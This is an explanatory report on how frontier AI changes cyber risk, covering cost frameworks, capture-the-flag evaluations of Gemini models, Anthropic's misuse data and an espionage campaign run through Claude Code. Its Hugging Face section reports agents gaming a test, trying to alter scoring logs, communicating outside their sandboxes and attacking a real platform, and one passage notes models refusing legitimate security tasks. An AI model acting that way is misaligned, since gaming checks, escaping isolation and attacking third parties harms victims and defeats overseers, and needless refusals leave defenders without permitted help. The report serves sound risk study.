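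They applied this to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In seven, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. None of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest factor in any of them. This counts against a simple version of the cost collapse argument, in which AI matters mainly because it lets each attacker launch more attacks.

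But it is weak evidence. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the others, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imitate five experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

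The two methods suit different purposes. Rodriguez and his co-authors offer the kind of breakdown a company needs to decide which stage of an attack to defend. But a regulator deciding how much risk to accept needs an estimate of harm, and a cost differential score doesn't provide one.

### Whether cheaper attacks mean more attacks

The cost collapse argument also assumes that attackers respond to lower costs. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses an economic model in which they attack only if they expect to gain more than they spend. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of stealing $100,000 has an expected gain of $10,000. If it costs $12,000, it isn't worth trying, but a 29% saving would bring the cost down to $8,520 and make it profitable. An attack with the same expected gain that costs $20,000 would still lose money after the same saving, and one that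 costs $5,000 was already profitable. The number of new attacks therefore depends on how many possible attacks cost only slightly more than their expected gain before the saving.

Besides money and working time, the risk of being caught also holds attackers back. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will bring in more attackers partly by making attacks harder to trace, so that more people are willing to take the risk. The expert survey did not include the risk of arrest in its cost estimates. A model could therefore encourage attacks by making them harder to trace, which the survey's figures would miss, or reduce the money and time they take without persuading people who still fear being caught.

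Attackers may also distrust AI tools that fail unpredictably. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) counters that ready-made phishing kits were unreliable at first but still profitable at scale. This argument is convincing for mass crime, where attackers lose little from a failed attempt, but less so for espionage, where one mistake can expose an operation that took years to prepare.

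### Whose estimates, and which attacks

Ten experts from one company are a narrow source for numbers this uncertain. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, the difference between $100 and $100 million. Google's experts know how professionals attack well-defended systems, but they may know less about how a small criminal group spends its time.

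The salary is another weakness. Murray and colleagues put the pay of a Russian cyber expert at about $30,000 a year, against the $500,000 in the survey. The choice of salary affects the stages' shares only because attackers also pay for things other than labour. Suppose a stage takes 20 days of work and $10,000 of equipment. Labour makes up 80% of its cost at the survey's salary, but only 19% at $30,000 a year. A lower salary would therefore reduce the shares of stages that need mostly labour and raise the shares of those that need expensive purchases.

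The thirteen attacks are also a selective sample. Like ATLAS, the survey could cover only attacks somebody discovered, and attackers rarely reveal what they spent. Google's private threat intelligence is an advantage here, and Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could use such data. But past cases can't provide a starting cost for an attack nobody has attempted, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists bottleneck analysis and a shared, standardised dataset of past operations among the field's first tasks.

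## What the tests found and how the findings have aged

To try out the framework, Rodriguez and his co-authors tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* explains that they avoided public challenges because a model may have seen the solutions in its training data. Outside organisations, including the AI security company Pattern Labs, helped them write new challenges.

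### The 50 challenges

For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the test system and a tool for running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A separate program ran each command and returned the output to the model, which then chose its next step. The model could issue up to 30 commands, one at a time. An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, its output or the model's own text.

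In some challenges, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or program. In others, it had to do a task without setting off security software, or work its way through a simulated network. Of the 50 challenges, 18 were variants of the other 32.

The authors sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty. "Strawman" tasks only checked that the model could follow simple orders. Easy ones should be within reach of someone with limited experience in security. Medium ones took several steps, such as combining two flaws, and hard ones could trouble an experienced professional. The March and April 2025 versions of the paper give different results:

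| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved (March version) | Solved (April version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 11 |

The April version is current, and its total also fits the paper's details better. A list of the solved challenges, which excludes the strawman tasks, contains four easy, four medium and one hard challenge.

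The March version also reported 209 successes in 1,270 runs, or 16%. The model attempted each challenge about 25 times on average, and a single success counted as solving it. The model may have been able to solve a few of the unsolved challenges, because a model that seldom succeeds can easily fail 25 times in a row.

### Results by skill

The authors also grouped the challenges by the skill they tested:

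| Skill | Share solved | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only percentages, but if each challenge belongs to one group, these are the only counts that match them and add up to 11 out of 50. The groups are small, and one more success in reconnaissance or exploitation would have doubled that group's rate.

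The details make the 40% for operational security look less impressive. The six evasion challenges on the list of solved challenges are all versions of two tasks: searching a large file system for the flag and encrypting a large file system, both without being noticed. The model did best when the instructions explained how the detection worked. Against a simple monitor that watched running programs, it completed the search in 50% of runs with that explanation and 5% without it. For encryption, the rates were 44% and 10%. Against Wazuh, a real security monitoring product, it completed the search in only 10% of runs, with or without the explanation. Attackers sometimes know which product a victim uses, but they seldom have a full description of its setup.

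The model failed in two main ways. It made simple mistakes in commands, such as choosing the wrong option or inventing one. It also fell back on generic methods of attack, and sometimes got stuck trying slight variations of the same one. The mistakes in commands mattered more in long tasks. If a model gets each command right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete a five-command task 77% of the time but a 20-command task only 36% of the time. The authors suggest that the model did better at operational security partly because those tasks needed fewer commands in a row. The ranking of skills may therefore reflect the length of the tasks as much as what AI is good at.

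### From solve rates to advice for defenders

Rodriguez and his co-authors concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack or help significantly with a high-impact one. In their view, the AI of the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also argued that researchers had concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws and had neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). They called for more attention to reconnaissance inside networks and to long attacks across many machines.

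The authors recommended that defenders look for gaps in detection at the stages of an attack where a model shows promise. Evasion mostly helps with installation and with command and control, for example when an attacker hides messages to a compromised computer in ordinary web traffic. They also proposed that red teams imitate how particular attackers would operate with AI. Their example is APT42, an Iranian espionage group that tricks journalists, academics and activists into giving up access to their accounts. The red team would combine the group's known methods with evidence of which steps AI makes easier, then check whether the defenders notice the attack.

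The experiment supports this advice only loosely, because it didn't measure costs. The authors shaded a chart of six attack types and seven stages to show where AI might reduce costs, but they published no cost differential scores and no figures for how long a person would take on the same challenges. Estimating costs from solve rates therefore required judgement. The expert survey is even some evidence against prioritising evasion, since installation had the smallest average share of an attack's cost, although many attacks can still fail at a low-cost stage.

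The tests are also weak evidence of how much the model could help a person, because Gemini worked alone and a skilled attacker could correct a mistyped option in seconds. The limit of 30 commands may have hidden some ability too, since every failed command used up a turn. But most of the challenges were much simpler than a company's network, which can have hundreds of machines. The authors criticise capture-the-flag tests for this reason, although they used the same format.

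The finding that AI offered attackers no breakthrough came from tests of one early model in Google's faster, cheaper line. It was never strong evidence about other models, and newer ones have since made it outdated.

### Later Gemini models and harder tests

By November 2025, the hard challenges could measure little further improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a set of 50 challenges built with an outside company, apparently the same ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models and at most one for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

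Part of that rise comes from better testing conditions. The newer models could search the web and run Python programs, and they were instructed to plan and revise their plans. They also had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 22% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Still, more attempts alone are unlikely to explain a jump from one challenge to 11. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but experts who read the transcripts judged that it could probably have solved both without them.

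Google DeepMind had expected the old challenges to become too easy, and had 13 harder ones built. Each simulates a complete attack, in which a model might have to research a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. Together they cover all seven attack types in the 2025 framework. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges.

These two results are compatible because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once. Suppose a model succeeds at each stage of an attack in one attempt out of ten. Given enough attempts, it will pass a separate test of every stage. But if it must complete four stages in a row without retries, it will succeed on average only once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴). High scores on single skills can therefore greatly overstate a model's ability to carry out an attack on its own.

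Google DeepMind uses these results to decide whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could add to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Passing a lower alert threshold means that a model may be getting close. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. It based that judgement partly on expert estimates of what each stage of past attacks had cost, as in the 2025 framework, and on its own estimates of how much of each stage AI could automate. The company therefore still used the cost argument after the 2025 paper, but the result it published was still a count of solved challenges and a verdict from experts.

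Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion in May 2026. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model remained below the critical level in additional cyber tests, but doesn't give the number of challenges it solved. That conclusion doesn't cover the next generation, which Google DeepMind assessed separately in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Results from outside Google show that progress was general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models in 2023 could complete cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI's scale differs from the one in the 2025 framework, but Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only half of the tasks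 that its testers considered apprentice level, so it was probably some way behind the best models of that year.

### What attackers ask AI to do

Records of misuse can show whether attackers want the skills that the framework emphasised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK.

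Defence evasion was the most common tactic, and 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for it. About 65% wanted help disguising files or code, and 55% wanted to weaken a victim's defences. This is good evidence that evasion deserved more attention. But the figure counts accounts that sought help, whether or not they got what they asked for, so it cannot be compared with Gemini's 40% success rate.

Malware development was also very common, involving 560 accounts, or 67%. Far fewer attackers used Claude once inside a network. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others. The evidence on reconnaissance is more mixed. ATT&CK separates research before a break-in from "discovery", or looking around afterwards, while the 2025 framework's reconnaissance tests covered both. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw 8.9% more attempts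 to discover accounts on a victim's system and 8.6% less phishing. This suggests attackers had begun to use AI more during a break-in and less in preparing for one.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all misuse of Claude, let alone of other models. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average, but this is partly because the score treats such activity as especially harmful.

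The highest-scoring case is a problem for any method that looks at attacks one stage at a time. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used, but it stood out for the software it built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software connected the agent to ordinary security testing tools, so the agent could scan a target, break in, move through the network and take data, choosing its next step as it went.

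In the same month that Google DeepMind reported no complete attacks by Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic described real attacks in which an AI agent did much of the work. The models and targets differed, and GTG-1002 could choose whom to attack and try again when it failed. Its success suggests that a test can miss a good deal of what a model can do if evaluators put less effort into the surrounding software than attackers do. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

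### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, at the time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research.

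The break-in grew out of the agents' cheating on a test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to alter its logs. Although the agents ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another, about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

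The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they note. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The incident therefore shows what advanced agents could do in mid-2026, but it shows much less about what criminals could do with the products available to them.

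A test like the 2025 experiment, in which a single model had 30 commands and nobody to work with, cannot show what hundreds of agents might achieve by sharing discoveries for a week. The break-in also exposes a weakness in automatic scoring. A program that checks only for the right string can't distinguish solving the challenge from getting the string some other way, so evaluators have to read the transcripts as well.

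The incident doesn't fit the cost argument well either. The 2025 framework lists autonomous agents as a source of new risks, but its score measures how much a model reduces an attacker's expenses. At Hugging Face, no attacker decided that an attack had become cheap enough to try. A developer worried about this kind of incident needs to know how skilled its agents are, what they will do without permission, and what could stop them.

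### Rodriguez in 2026, and the gains for defenders

Rodriguez's account of the threat has become much more urgent. *Where Frontier AI Security and Cyber Are Heading*, the abstract of his 2026 talk at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that offensive capabilities grew faster in the past year than the field expected. He writes that models can now find zero-day vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run multi-stage attacks from start to finish, more cheaply and reliably than a few months before. In 2025, he and his co-authors found that a model often mistyped its commands. They also predicted that models would improve significantly, so the talk updates their earlier conclusion more than it contradicts it.

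The abstract contains no figures, but other evidence supports its main claims. GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face agents both carried out multi-stage attacks. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

Rodriguez also warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. AISI puts the gap at four to eight months. This matters for defence because nobody can ban attackers who run a model on their own computers. Anthropic could ban 832 accounts only because the attackers were using its service. If the gap stays this small, restrictions on the leading models mainly give defenders time to prepare.

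Rodriguez thinks the main question is whether defenders can close security gaps faster than an adversary can open them. AI clearly helps with part of that work. According to the 2025 paper, entrants in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already built systems that found and fixed flaws in real open-source software without human help. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported that 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of Gemini specialised for security, was significantly better than the ordinary version at finding serious flaws in complex programs such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. It also did better on the system that checks new changes to Chrome's code, in a test based on undisclosed flaws.

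Attackers can use the same skill, so developers have begun to control who gets it first. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders before other users in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Anthropic blocks some requests outright and handles riskier ones that could have a legitimate use through a programme for verified security professionals. Such controls can also hinder defenders. In its Chrome test, Google DeepMind found that competing models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 refused the tasks.

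Guru and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to find flaws before they release software. They also expect a difficult transition and urge organisations to repair known flaws faster. Google's tests measure how well a model finds flaws, which is only the first step in repairing them. Until an organisation installs the repair, an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaw and use it.
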